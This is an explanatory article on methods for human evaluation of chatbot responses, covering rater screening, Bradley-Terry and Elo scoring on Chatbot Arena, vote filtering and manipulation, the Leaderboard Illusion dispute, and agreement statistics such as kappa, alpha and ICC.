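With only two raters per response, researchers can't tell which of two conflicting scores is the outlier. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) had two trained people score each response from 1 to 5, and they gave identical scores 52.2% of the time. The researchers excluded the 17% of cases where the scores were two or more points apart, which raises exact agreement among the rest to 63%. The exclusion also makes the remaining set easier for an LLM judge, because people found the excluded responses hard to score. Collecting a third rating for each excluded response would have increased the number of ratings by less than 9%.

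### Comparing a rater with the panel

Researchers usually find odd raters by correlating each person's scores with the average of everyone else's. A strict rater who ranks the responses as others do will still have a high correlation, because correlation doesn't depend on how severe or spread out the scores are. The average should exclude the rater's own scores, which would inflate the correlation. If three people clicked at random, each person's scores would correlate about 0.58 with the average of all three.

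Much of this practice comes from telecommunications, where engineers have long asked people to rate the quality of calls and videos. The standards body ITU-T publishes the methods. Many papers cite its recommendation P.913, *Methods for the subjective assessment of video quality, audio quality* (2021), but ITU-T moved the content to P.910 and deleted P.913 in February 2024. *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), an edition of P.910, lists both correlation screening and a method of weighting raters in its table of contents. ITU-T approved a newer edition of P.910 in July 2026.

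P.910's correlation screening removes raters whose correlation with the average is below 0.75, recalculates the average and repeats until everyone left passes (Viola and Janowski, 2025, *A Framework for Simulating Subjective Experiments*).

ITU-T's P.808, *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021), covers speech tests with online workers. A companion ITU-T report, *Subjective evaluation of media quality using a crowdsourcing approach* (2018), recommends removing all ratings from anyone who fails a validity check, who has more than one potential outlier (found with a box plot or a threshold of 3.29 standard deviations), or whose average scores for the test conditions correlate below 0.25 with the panel's. *TDMD* (2023), a study of animated 3D models, set its correlation limit at 0.8. Pinson (2015) calls such limits "essentially educated guesses" in *Subject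 Screening*, a guide from a US government laboratory.

A limit that suits video can be far too strict for chatbot responses. Almost everyone agrees that badly compressed video looks bad, but people differ more about the quality of a letter of advice. If a single rater's reliability is r, a typical rater's correlation with the rest of the panel can be no more than about √r, however large the panel. This maximum is 0.55 for r = 0.3 and 0.66 for the twelve students who scored MT-Bench answers, whose reliability was at best about 0.43. Requiring a correlation of at least 0.75 would therefore exclude typical, attentive raters in both cases.

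The limit of one potential outlier penalises people who rate more items. For bell-shaped scores, a box plot flags about 0.7% of a careful person's ratings. The chance of two or more flags is then 0.9% for someone who rates 20 items and 41% for someone who rates 200. A limit on the percentage of flagged ratings is fairer.

BT.500, an older standard for television, rejects a viewer if more than 5% of their scores are outlying and those scores are fairly evenly divided between high and low. A score is outlying if it is at least 2 standard deviations from the mean for that video, or at least 4.47 if the scores don't look normally distributed.

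Pinson warns that BT.500 can discard a viewer who is consistently harsh but ranks the videos as everyone else does. The condition about high and low scores should usually protect this viewer, because nearly all their outlying scores would be low. A viewer whose scores are widely spread is at greater risk, because they score good videos too high and bad ones too low.

Viola and Janowski tested these methods on simulated experiments with 24 viewers and 160 videos, in which they shuffled some viewers' scores. Correlation screening identified every viewer whose scores were fully shuffled, even when they were the majority. BT.500 missed many of them, and in one scenario it identified none once there were 17, because the random scores inflated the standard deviations. With ten shuffled viewers, the typical error in a video's average was 0.52 points on a five-point scale without screening and at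 most 0.27 with BT.500.

Even without screening, the averages correlated at about 0.95 or more with true quality, so the random viewers had changed the scores much more than they had changed the order of the videos. The simulated viewers differed only in severity and noise, not in taste, so the simulation can't show how often correlation screening removes a careful person who likes different things.

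### Does removing people improve the results?

Real experiments rarely have a known true answer, but a speech study in Berlin used ratings by 24 listeners in a laboratory as a close substitute. In *Outliers Detection vs. Control Questions to Ensure Reliable Results in Crowdsourcing*, Zequeira Jiménez, Fernández Gallardo and Möller (2018) had 53 online listeners rate 200 speech clips on a five-point scale. They cleaned the online data in several ways and compared the resulting averages for each clip with the laboratory ratings.

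| What they removed | Ratings removed | Correlation with laboratory | Typical difference from laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.864 | 0.474 |
| Three workers who failed checks | 320 | 0.862 | 0.476 |
| All workers who failed checks | 780 | 0.854 | 0.480 |
| Extreme outlying ratings | 122 | 0.863 | 0.477 |
| Workers with three or more outliers | 1,480 | 0.867 | 0.474 |
| Both kinds of outlier, plus outliers from workers who failed checks | 1,546 | 0.868 | 0.479 |

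The combined method discarded 1,546 of the 4,840 ratings (32%), which raised the correlation by 0.004 and slightly increased the typical difference. Zequeira Jiménez and colleagues nevertheless recommend it for "more accurate results", which is hard to justify from these figures. They recommend removing only the extreme outliers as the cheapest option, but removing nothing was cheaper and did slightly better on both measures.

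Cleaning made so little difference partly because each clip had at least 24 ratings, so a few careless ones hardly moved its average. If the discarded ratings were as good as the others, removing a third of the data increased the standard errors by about 21%.

Another speech study suggests that the submissions caught by such filters can be much less reliable than the rest. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, ran the same test on five days with about 89 new workers each day. The day-to-day reliability of the results was 0.719 for submissions that passed every filter and 0.286 for those that failed. The failed group was much smaller, which by itself makes its averages noisier.

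The two studies are compatible, since even very bad submissions can do little harm if they are rare and each item has many ratings. Naderi and Cutler also filtered mostly on raters' conduct, such as whether they had played every clip to the end and answered a known question correctly, and did not require them to agree with the majority.

### Competence models and agreement targets

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, uses disagreement in a more refined way than a correlation limit. It assumes that every item has one right label and that, on each item, a rater either knows it or guesses. A rater's competence c is the share of items on which they know the label, so

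probability of a right label = c + (1 − c) × g

where g is the probability that a guess from that rater is right. With two options and even guessing, a rater with a competence of 0.8 is right 90% of the time, and one with a competence of 0.2 is right 60% of the time. The program has no answer key. It estimates the labels from the ratings, estimates each rater's competence from those labels, and repeats until the estimates settle.

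MACE can then select a label that only a minority of raters chose. Suppose the rater with a competence of 0.8 chooses A and two raters with a competence of 0.2 choose B. The odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4 to 1. Weighting raters this way makes sense for a factual question, such as whether a response gives the correct date. On a matter of taste there is no single right label, and MACE will give people low competence scores for having a minority preference.

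In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (October 2026) used MACE to remove raters until agreement reached a target. They asked crowd workers to judge from a tweet how long its writer would stay in a city, and collected five labels per tweet. They dropped about 30% of the labels for failed checks or random clicking. In each batch they also repeatedly removed the worker with the lowest MACE competence and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) until it reached at least 0.6. The final alpha averaged 0.68, with about 2.5 labels left per tweet.

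The alpha of 0.68 mostly reflects the stopping rule, because the researchers kept removing raters until the figure was high enough. It is therefore a weaker reason to trust the labels than it would normally be. Such a procedure can also select raters who agree by chance. If five people answer ten yes/no questions by tossing coins, there is more than a 40% chance that at least one pair will match on eight or more, which is a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.6 or higher.

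Labels from another source are a better test. Yu and colleagues also had language models label the tweets, and dropped two models that agreed poorly with the rest. The final human and model labels matched on only 36% of tweets. I calculate from their table that they would have matched on 46% if the two sets had been unrelated.

 

This shows that two groups can each agree well among themselves and still contradict each other. It doesn't show that the workers were wrong, since a closer look found mistakes by both the workers and the models.

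Researchers who want to filter raters by competence can select them using half of the items and measure agreement on the other half. This prevents lucky selection from inflating the measured agreement, but the remaining raters may still agree because they share a mistake or a taste.

### The order of cleaning

Cleaning should begin by removing careless raters, identified mainly by the attention checks and other evidence of conduct described earlier. Their scores would otherwise distort the averages used to judge everyone else, and converting those scores to z-scores would magnify their noise. The remaining ratings should then be normalised before the search for outlying ratings begins.

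Searching for outliers before normalising finds the wrong ratings. If four raters average 80 across the study and a harsher rater, who saw equally good responses, averages 52, the harsher rater's ordinary ratings can look like outliers.

| | Four lenient raters | Harsh rater |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1, original scores | 78, 80, 81, 83 | 52 |
| Response 1, minus each rater's mean | −2, 0, +1, +3 | 0 |
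| Response 2, original scores | 79, 80, 81, 82 | 80 |
| Response 2, minus each rater's mean | −1, 0, +1, +2 | +28 |

In the original scores, the 52 looks like an outlier and the harsh rater's 80 looks normal. After normalisation, the 52 is ordinary for a harsh rater, and the 80 is the score to check. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) reports that P.913 also corrected for severity before its other steps.

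An outlying rating found after normalisation has already affected the rater's mean and standard deviation. If a rater who gave 20 ratings typed 8 instead of 80, their mean is 3.6 points too low and their standard deviation is too large. Researchers should correct or remove the error and normalise once more. They should not repeat the search until no outliers are left, because each removal shrinks the standard deviation and can make the next most extreme rating look like an outlier.

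### Who gets excluded

Removing raters for disagreeing with the others can change a study's results. Suppose 80% of raters give system A 75 and system B 65, while the other 20% give A 55 and B 75. A leads by 71 to 67 on average. If the minority is removed for correlating too weakly with the other raters, A's lead grows from 4 points to 10, and the results no longer show that a fifth of the raters preferred B.

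A rater who applies a different threshold can also look like an outlier. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new rater judged that 66.7% of items expressed stigma, while two returning raters judged that 30.0% and 24.7% did. Chance-corrected agreement between the new rater and the returning raters was only 0.08 and 0.11. Because their rates differed so much, the new rater could have agreed with the first returning rater on at most 63% of the items, even if both had ranked them identically from least to most stigmatising. The new rater may have needed more training, or the returning raters may have grown used to each other's habits. Removing the new rater would have raised agreement without showing which explanation was right.

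It is safer to repair the instructions first and keep the disagreement that remains. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes using about 50 practice items to find ambiguities and missing rules before five people labelled each real item. The researchers argue that the remaining disagreements were genuine, because the five people all chose different labels for only about 1% of items. This is limited evidence, since an unclear rule could also split raters between just two labels.

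A fixed minimum correlation can also exclude attentive raters because the responses they were given were close in quality and so harder to tell apart. Suppose quality varies between responses with a standard deviation of 15 points and an attentive rater's noise has a standard deviation of 10. The rater's scores will correlate with quality at 0.83. If the same person rates responses whose quality has a standard deviation of only 5, the correlation falls to 0.45.

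The bias is worse when a system's faults cause its ratings to be excluded. Suppose 10% of system A's responses are gibberish, which raters correctly score 10 after a two-second glance, and the rest average 80. A's true average is 73, below system B's 76. A rule that deletes every rating made in under five seconds would remove the gibberish and raise A's average to 80. To guard against this, researchers can judge raters on separate check items that are the same for everyone, and compare how many ratings each system loses.

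There is a reasonable case for excluding almost no raters. According to Pinson, many psychologists think that researchers who can't explain why someone scored differently should treat the difference as real. They would still exclude a person who clearly misunderstood the task, for example by using the scale upside down. A strongly negative correlation with the panel is good evidence of that mistake, but a correlation of 0.4 on a question of taste isn't evidence of any mistake. It also helps to report the results under more than one exclusion rule.

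### Medians, trimming and weights

Researchers can use the median to limit the influence of outlying ratings without deciding which ones are wrong. The median of 70, 72, 75, 78 and 20 is 72, and it would still be 72 if the last score were 0. But with many normally distributed ratings, a median needs about 57% more of them to be as precise as a mean. The median is also very coarse on a five-point scale, where most decent responses may have a median of 4.

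A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. Dropping one score from each end of the example leaves 70, 72 and 75, with a mean of 72.3. Unlike the FED rule, trimming removes the same share of scores from both ends and doesn't imply that they were mistakes. Agreement should still be calculated from all the ratings.

Both methods can hide a divided panel. Nawała and colleagues give the example of 24 people who score something on a five-point scale, with nine 1s, no 2s, ten 3s and five 4s. The median is 3 and the mean is 2.5, but more than a third chose the lowest score. They suggest that such a pattern may come from two different groups, such as experts and novices, which researchers should not analyse as one.

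Weighting is a gentler treatment for unreliable raters. *Adversarial Stress Testing of Outlier Detection in Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (2025) calls discarding people's data "hard" outlier detection and reducing its weight "soft". The model by Li, Bampis and colleagues is a soft method:

score = quality + rater's bias + rater's inconsistency × random noise

The software starts from each item's average score and calculates each rater's bias, which is how far they tend to score above or below that average. It estimates the rater's inconsistency from the differences that remain after removing this bias. It then recalculates each item's quality, weighting each rater by 1/inconsistency², and repeats the steps until the results stop changing.

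Suppose three raters have inconsistencies of 10, 10 and 30 points, so their weights are in the ratio 9 : 9 : 1. If their scores after removing bias are 70, 74 and 35, the plain average is 59.7 and the weighted average is 70.1. The standard error falls from 11.1 points to 6.9. Dropping the third rater would give 7.1, so most of the improvement comes from no longer giving that rater equal weight.

In the simulations by Viola and Janowski, this method estimated quality about as accurately as correlation screening, and sometimes slightly better. It needs no cut-off, but it measures inconsistency by distance from the consensus, so it gives less weight to raters with unusual taste as well as to careless ones. With only a few raters per item, a rater with a high weight can also pull the estimates towards their own scores, which makes the rater look more consistent and raises their weight further.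 Equal weights are safer in a study with three raters per response.

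## Turning pairwise choices into scores, including public votes

When raters choose between two responses, differences in how severely they judge cancel out, but the study produces wins, losses and ties instead of scores. A win rate summarises these well enough for two systems. When there are three or more, however, win rates can rank systems in the wrong order if they faced different opponents.

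Suppose systems A and B each took part in 150 comparisons, against the same strong system and the same weak one.

| | Wins against the strong system | Wins against the weak system | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 48 of 120 (40%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 48% |
| System B | 10 of 30 (33%) | 90 of 120 (75%) | 67% |

A did better against both opponents, but B has the higher overall win rate because it mostly faced the weaker opponent. Comparing every pair equally often would solve this, but 50 systems make 1,225 pairs, and public comparison sites keep adding new systems.

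### The Bradley-Terry model and Elo points

The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each system a score, and the gap between two scores determines how often one system should beat the other:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The 10 and the 400 are conventions from the Elo ratings used in chess. Turned round, the formula converts a win rate into a gap:

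gap = 400 × log₁₀(win rate / (1 − win rate))

A 60% win rate corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70 points. A 55% win rate corresponds to about 35 points, 75% to 191 and 90% to 382.

In the example, the strong system beats A 60% of the time and B 67% of the time, so it is 70 points above A and 120 above B. The weak system is 241 points below A and 191 below B. Both sets of comparisons put A 50 points ahead of B, so A should beat B 57% of the time, although the two were never compared directly.

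Real results aren't this consistent, so software finds the scores that make all the observed choices most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so somebody has to fix one score. Arena fixed the score of Mixtral 8x7B, an older model, at 1,114 points.

Elo's original method updates the scores after every match:

new score = old score + K × (result − expected result)

K sets how much each vote can change the scores. If two systems start at 1,000 points, K is 32, and each wins one vote against the other, the winner of the second vote ends about 3 points ahead. Giving later results more weight makes sense for chess players, whose recent games are better evidence of their current strength, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't improve between votes. Arena originally used Elo's method and then switched to fitting scores to all the votes at once, though people still call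 the results Elo scores.

The Bradley-Terry model needs a chain of comparisons linking all the systems, just as the additive model needs overlap between raters. It also can't represent circular triads. If a system wins every comparison, its estimated score grows without limit.

It takes many votes to detect a small gap between two systems' scores. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a system's score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±22 points. Arena therefore lists each system's rank with the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow. If three systems have intervals of 1,495–1,505, 1,490–1,498 and 1,474–1,486, the first two could each rank first or second, and the last ranks third.

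Researchers can save some votes by choosing the pairs of models that would reduce uncertainty most. In a simulation in *Chatbot Arena*, choosing pairs at random took 54% more votes than this method to estimate every pair's win rate with the same precision, but only 5% more to estimate the scores a leaderboard needs.

### Ties

The basic model does not allow for ties. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Arena handles them by counting each win or loss twice and each tie as one win and one loss, so a tie is worth half a win to each system.

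The treatment of ties can double the gap between two scores. In the earlier example of 30 wins for A, 20 for B and 50 ties, A leads by 35 points if ties count as half-wins and by 70 if they are discarded. Some extended models include a threshold that the difference between two responses must exceed before a rater picks a winner, and under one common version A leads by 47 points. Published gaps are comparable only if the studies treated ties the same way.

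### Estimating each rater's ability

The Bradley-Terry model treats all raters as equally good at telling responses apart. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, add an ability for each rater and estimate it along with the systems' scores:

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × gap))

When two systems' scores differ by 1 on this formula's scale, a rater with an ability of 2 prefers the better system 88% of the time, and a rater with an ability of 1 does so 73% of the time. A rater with an ability of 0 chooses at random, and one with an ability of −1 prefers the better system only 27% of the time. Liu and colleagues treat negative abilities as a sign of an anomalous rater.

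The formula fits the data equally well if every ability and every score changes sign, so the software could return the ranking upside down. In five runs without a safeguard, two rankings came out in one order and three in the reverse. Liu and colleagues prevent this by making the abilities add up to 1, which assumes that most raters vote responsibly.

The method was tested on 2023 Chatbot Arena votes from the 42 people who had each voted at least 50 times. It predicted votes slightly better than the ordinary model, scoring 0.758 against 0.750 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference was not much larger than the variation between runs.

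The results were better when the researchers deliberately corrupted some people's votes. The method identified the corrupted voters with about 90% accuracy, and nearly all of them had negative abilities. However, the corrupted voters labelled "random" were easier to spot than people who really click at random, because the researchers changed every win into a tie or a loss, so these voters never gave their original answer. Someone who really clicks at random has a true ability of zero, so the estimate will fall below zero only about half the time.

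A careful person with unusual taste can also get a negative ability, because Liu and colleagues mainly measure consistency with other raters, as they acknowledge. If that person stays in the data, the model reverses their votes, so a vote for A lowers A's score. In a study with recruited raters, it is safer to treat a negative ability as a reason to look at that rater's attention checks.

### Collecting votes without recruiting raters

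Chatbot Arena opened in 2023, was later renamed LMArena, and has been called Arena since early 2026. By June 2026, it had more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes. Visitors can pick the better response, call a tie or say that both are bad, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains. They can also continue the conversation before voting.

Arena used to count votes only from people who had chosen to compare models. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of its ordinary single-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and in May it started counting those votes too. The prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding.

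Public votes don't allow most of the checks that a controlled study relies on. In text comparisons, usually only the person who wrote the prompt votes on a pair of responses, so there is no second vote to measure agreement. According to LMArena, about 70% of each month's prompts were new. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes. That is an average of fewer than three each, far too few to estimate a person's ability or taste. The 42 voters in the *am-ELO* test came from a dataset with 13,000 internet addresses.

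To check the quality of some votes, the site's founders had Berkeley graduate students judge a sample of the same comparisons, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up facts. According to *Chatbot Arena*, visitors agreed with individual students 73 to 83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pair of models and 90% on another. The founders attribute most of the difference to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

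Those errors made the better model's lead look smaller. GPT-4 Turbo beat Llama 2 13B in 81% of the visitors' comparisons, but in 87% and 89% of the two students' comparisons. Its lead was about 254 Elo points among visitors and 329 or 370 among the students. The founders also expected their visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, whose prompts and preferences may differ from those of most chatbot users.

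### Filtering the votes

Arena can't require its visitors to pass attention checks, so it cleans the votes afterwards. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes three main filters.

If thousands of visitors type the same greeting, the ranking will depend too heavily on how models answer it. Arena therefore counts how often each prompt appears and keeps only a limited number of votes for the most frequent 0.5%. This removes about 10% of all votes.

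Another filter removes conversations in which visitors try to find out which model they are talking to, for example by asking its name. A language model identifies these conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes.

Since September 2025 Arena has also removed votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous. In 2024 the founders tested a method of this kind, which compared each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. The test covered 25 people who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 who seemed normal. A strict setting caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one of the second. A looser setting caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight.

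Arena also adjusts for uneven numbers of comparisons by giving less weight to pairs that appear often. When it applied its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings barely changed.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

A model may win votes because its responses are long and attractively laid out. Arena's style control estimates this effect and removes it from the scores. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain that they added four differences between the two responses to the Bradley-Terry model: length, headings, bold text and lists. For length alone, the model would be

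gap in this comparison = A's score − B's score + c × (A's length − B's length) / (A's length + B's length)

The software estimates c, the effect of length, from all the votes. Dividing by the total length means that 20 extra words matter more in a short response than in a long one.

Suppose A beats B 64% of the time, a gap of 100 points, and always writes 400 words to B's 200. The length term is then 200/600 = 1/3. If c is 120 points, length accounts for 40 points of A's lead. The remaining 60 points are A's lead after style control, which means A would win 59% of the time if the responses were equally long.

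Length mattered much more than the other three features. With style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Style control can overcorrect when a response is both longer and better because it explains its reasoning, since part of the improvement may be attributed to style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this and suggest experiments that vary length at random. The effects of style also depend on the task. In August 2025 Arena returned to the unadjusted model as the default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there.

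Arena now uses the same technique for other biases. In the votes from converted chats, visitors favoured the response on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each effect.

### Careless votes and coordinated votes

Random votes shrink the gaps between systems but don't reverse them on average. If 20% of votes are random, a true win rate of 70% appears as 66%, by the same arithmetic as for random clickers earlier, and the lead falls from about 147 to 115 Elo points. The order of the systems should stay the same if the random votes are spread evenly.

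Coordinated votes are more dangerous because they all favour the same system. Suppose system A truly wins 55% of its comparisons with system B, and 10% of the votes come from people who always choose B. A's win rate falls to 0.9 × 55% = 49.5%, and B takes the lead. A system with a true win rate of 70% would stay ahead until such votes exceeded about 29% of the total.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, report that 10% poor votes can move models by up to five places, even when the voters are merely apathetic. This can be consistent with the arithmetic above because several models often have nearly equal scores, so a small shift can move one past several others. Careless votes can also change the order if they fall mostly on one system's comparisons. If a fifth of the votes on the 70% system were random and the votes on its rivals were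 not, it would lose about 32 points relative to them.

Hiding the models' names makes coordinated voting harder but doesn't prevent it. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred dishonest votes, among about 1.7 million, changed the top ranks, and a separate study that found people could often work out which model had written a response. The second study's suggested defences include requiring voters to log in, limiting how often they can vote and looking for suspicious patterns.

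### When two votes decide first place

A few votes can matter even without manipulation. Huang and colleagues searched public Arena data for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) put one version of GPT-4 ahead of another.

The second-placed version had surprisingly lost both votes to models ranked 43rd and 45th. These votes had unusual influence because, in a Bradley-Terry model, losing to a much weaker system lowers a score about twice as much as losing to an equal.

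Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking. Removing two votes at random would hardly ever matter, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. In the same test on basketball results, where nobody has to judge who won, removing only 17 of 109,892 games (0.015%) changed the top team. This kind of fragility therefore mainly shows that the leaders are close.

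Changing the leader on MT-Bench, a set of 80 prepared questions judged by experts, took 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%). Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and raters made the ranking more robust. They may be right, but MT-Bench compared only six models, and the number of votes needed also depends on the gap between first and second place.

This finding is a good reason to filter votes carefully, because a rule that removes 10% of them removes thousands of times as many as it took to change the leader here. If two systems are nearly tied, a reasonable change to the rule could put either one first, so researchers should report them as tied.

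### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena has an interest in defending its rankings.

Singh and colleagues complained mainly that companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see the scores and publish only the best. They argue that the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, even if the versions are equally good. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

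The size of this bias depends on the number of votes. With 1,000 votes, the standard error of a score is about 11 points. The best of 10 identical versions would score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. Singh and colleagues report much larger figures from a simulation, in one place about 100 points for 10 versions and in another about 50 points for 20.

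Arena objected that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would vary. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives about 14 points for that case, so Arena's estimate of the bias from noise looks about right. If some versions really are better, choosing the best one is ordinary product development, and the public benefits as long as the company releases that version.

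Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped. The 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance, but a company that could publish only the higher score would still have gained four places.

Part of the dispute was about what counts as an open model. Arena said its critics had wrongly claimed that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, when the true figure was 40.9%. In the published paper, fully open-source models account for 8.9% of the data and models whose weights anyone can download account for another 29.7%. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure.

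There was less agreement about fairness. Singh and colleagues found that on some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for the small company Reka. They also found that 205 of 243 public models had nearly stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena said that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for.

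More comparisons also give a company more prompts and votes to learn from. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the experiment doesn't show how many human votes the model would have gained. The objection is fair, but the experiment still suggests that companies can train for Arena's kind of prompt without making their models much better at other work.

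Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it keeps a public list of retired models. It also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. If Arena pools the old and new votes, adding 2,000 new votes to the original 1,000 would cut a 22-point bias to about 7 points. But companies can still test several versions and keep the results private, which Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to forbid.

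Fresh votes help only if they are for the same model. In April 2025, Arena said that the Llama 4 model Meta had entered was a version customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the public version separately. A company that wants a score to appear before its model's official release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical.

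## Measuring agreement and separating error from real disagreement

Unlike Arena, a controlled study can have several raters judge the same item, so researchers can measure how often the raters agree. Raters may disagree because they were careless, read the question differently or have different preferences. They may also agree only because they all made the same mistake.

### Four measures of agreement

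Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but raters who label at random also agree on some items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 responses good, and they agree on 86.

| | Second rater: good | Second rater: bad |
|---|---|---|
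| First rater: good | 83 | 7 |
| First rater: bad | 7 | 3 |

If each rater had called 90% of responses good at random, both would have said "good" 81% of the time and "bad" 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22. This is much lower than the raw agreement of 86% because the second rater agreed about only three of the ten responses that the first rater called bad.

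If each rater had instead called 50 responses good, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. Other corrections for chance can give very different scores from kappa. Hosking and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement in the original example as 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% and so gives a score of 0.83.

Ordinary kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as the same level of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives more weight to larger gaps. In its usual quadratic form, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

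Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even if each of them judged only some of the items:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For numerical scores, disagreement is the average squared difference between two scores. Suppose one rater scores four responses 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter rater scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The observed disagreement is 1. The average squared difference between any two of the eight scores is 3.43, so alpha is 1 − 1/3.43 = 0.71. The raters never give the same response the same score, so percent agreement is zero, but their scores correlate perfectly.

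The intraclass correlation, or ICC, also suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses:

ICC = response variance / (response variance + severity variance + leftover variance)

The leftover variance includes both taste and noise. If the standard deviations are 15 points for quality, 10 for severity and 10 for the leftover, the ICC is 225 / (225 + 100 + 100) = 0.53. A second version, called consistency, leaves out severity and gives 225/325 = 0.69. Consistency is appropriate when every rater scores every response, because severity then affects all the responses equally. The first version is appropriate when different raters score different responses.

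| Measure | Suitable data | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any labels | Ignores chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters choosing between categories (weighted for ordered scores) | Can be very low when one label is common |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, any kind of scale, gaps allowed | Depends on the mix of items |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores from several raters | Has several versions that give different answers |

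### Why 0.6 and 0.8 are only conventions

Many researchers treat agreement above 0.6 as acceptable and above 0.8 as good. By these thresholds, the same answers from the two raters above show less than acceptable agreement when measured by kappa (0.22) but good agreement when measured by AC1 (0.83). The kappa estimate is also imprecise, since with 100 responses its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.50.

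A common minimum for alpha is 0.667, which is supposed to permit tentative conclusions. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) measured agreement between people rating translations for 14 language pairs, and nearly all the pairs fell below that minimum. The researchers doubt that 0.667 is realistic for such a difficult and subjective task.

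English to Egyptian Arabic was the exception, with an alpha above 0.90 for every kind of text. About 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the instructions told raters to give any translation in the wrong language or variety a zero. The raters had applied an easy rule consistently, so the high alpha is little evidence of how well they could tell a good Egyptian Arabic translation from a fair one. Any agreement threshold has this weakness, because adding obviously terrible responses to a study raises agreement without making the raters any better.

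Whether ratings meet a threshold also depends on whether the reliability figure describes one rater or an average of several. Kappa, alpha and the ICC above describe individual raters, so hiring more people does not raise them. The average of several raters is more reliable. With five raters for each response, the Spearman-Brown formula raises the ICC from 0.53 to 225 / (225 + 200/5) = 0.85. Researchers could report either figure for the same data, but only the five-rater figure meets a threshold of 0.8.

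A study that uses average ratings should report the reliability of the average. But averaging only makes sense if the raters were trying to estimate the same thing.

### Noise or different judgements?

Developers who train models on human choices usually take a majority vote or an average and treat the remaining disagreement as noise. They have good reason to, because people misclick, get tired and contradict themselves, and averaging removes much of the resulting error.

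The opposing view is that raters can disagree without anyone being wrong. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) traces this view through a decade of research suggesting that disagreement may come from ambiguous text, subjective questions or differences in values. If so, a majority vote decides whose interpretation the model learns.

PRISM, the ratings dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues searched for contradictions, offers some evidence for this view. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. They asked each person for two conversations on any subject, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

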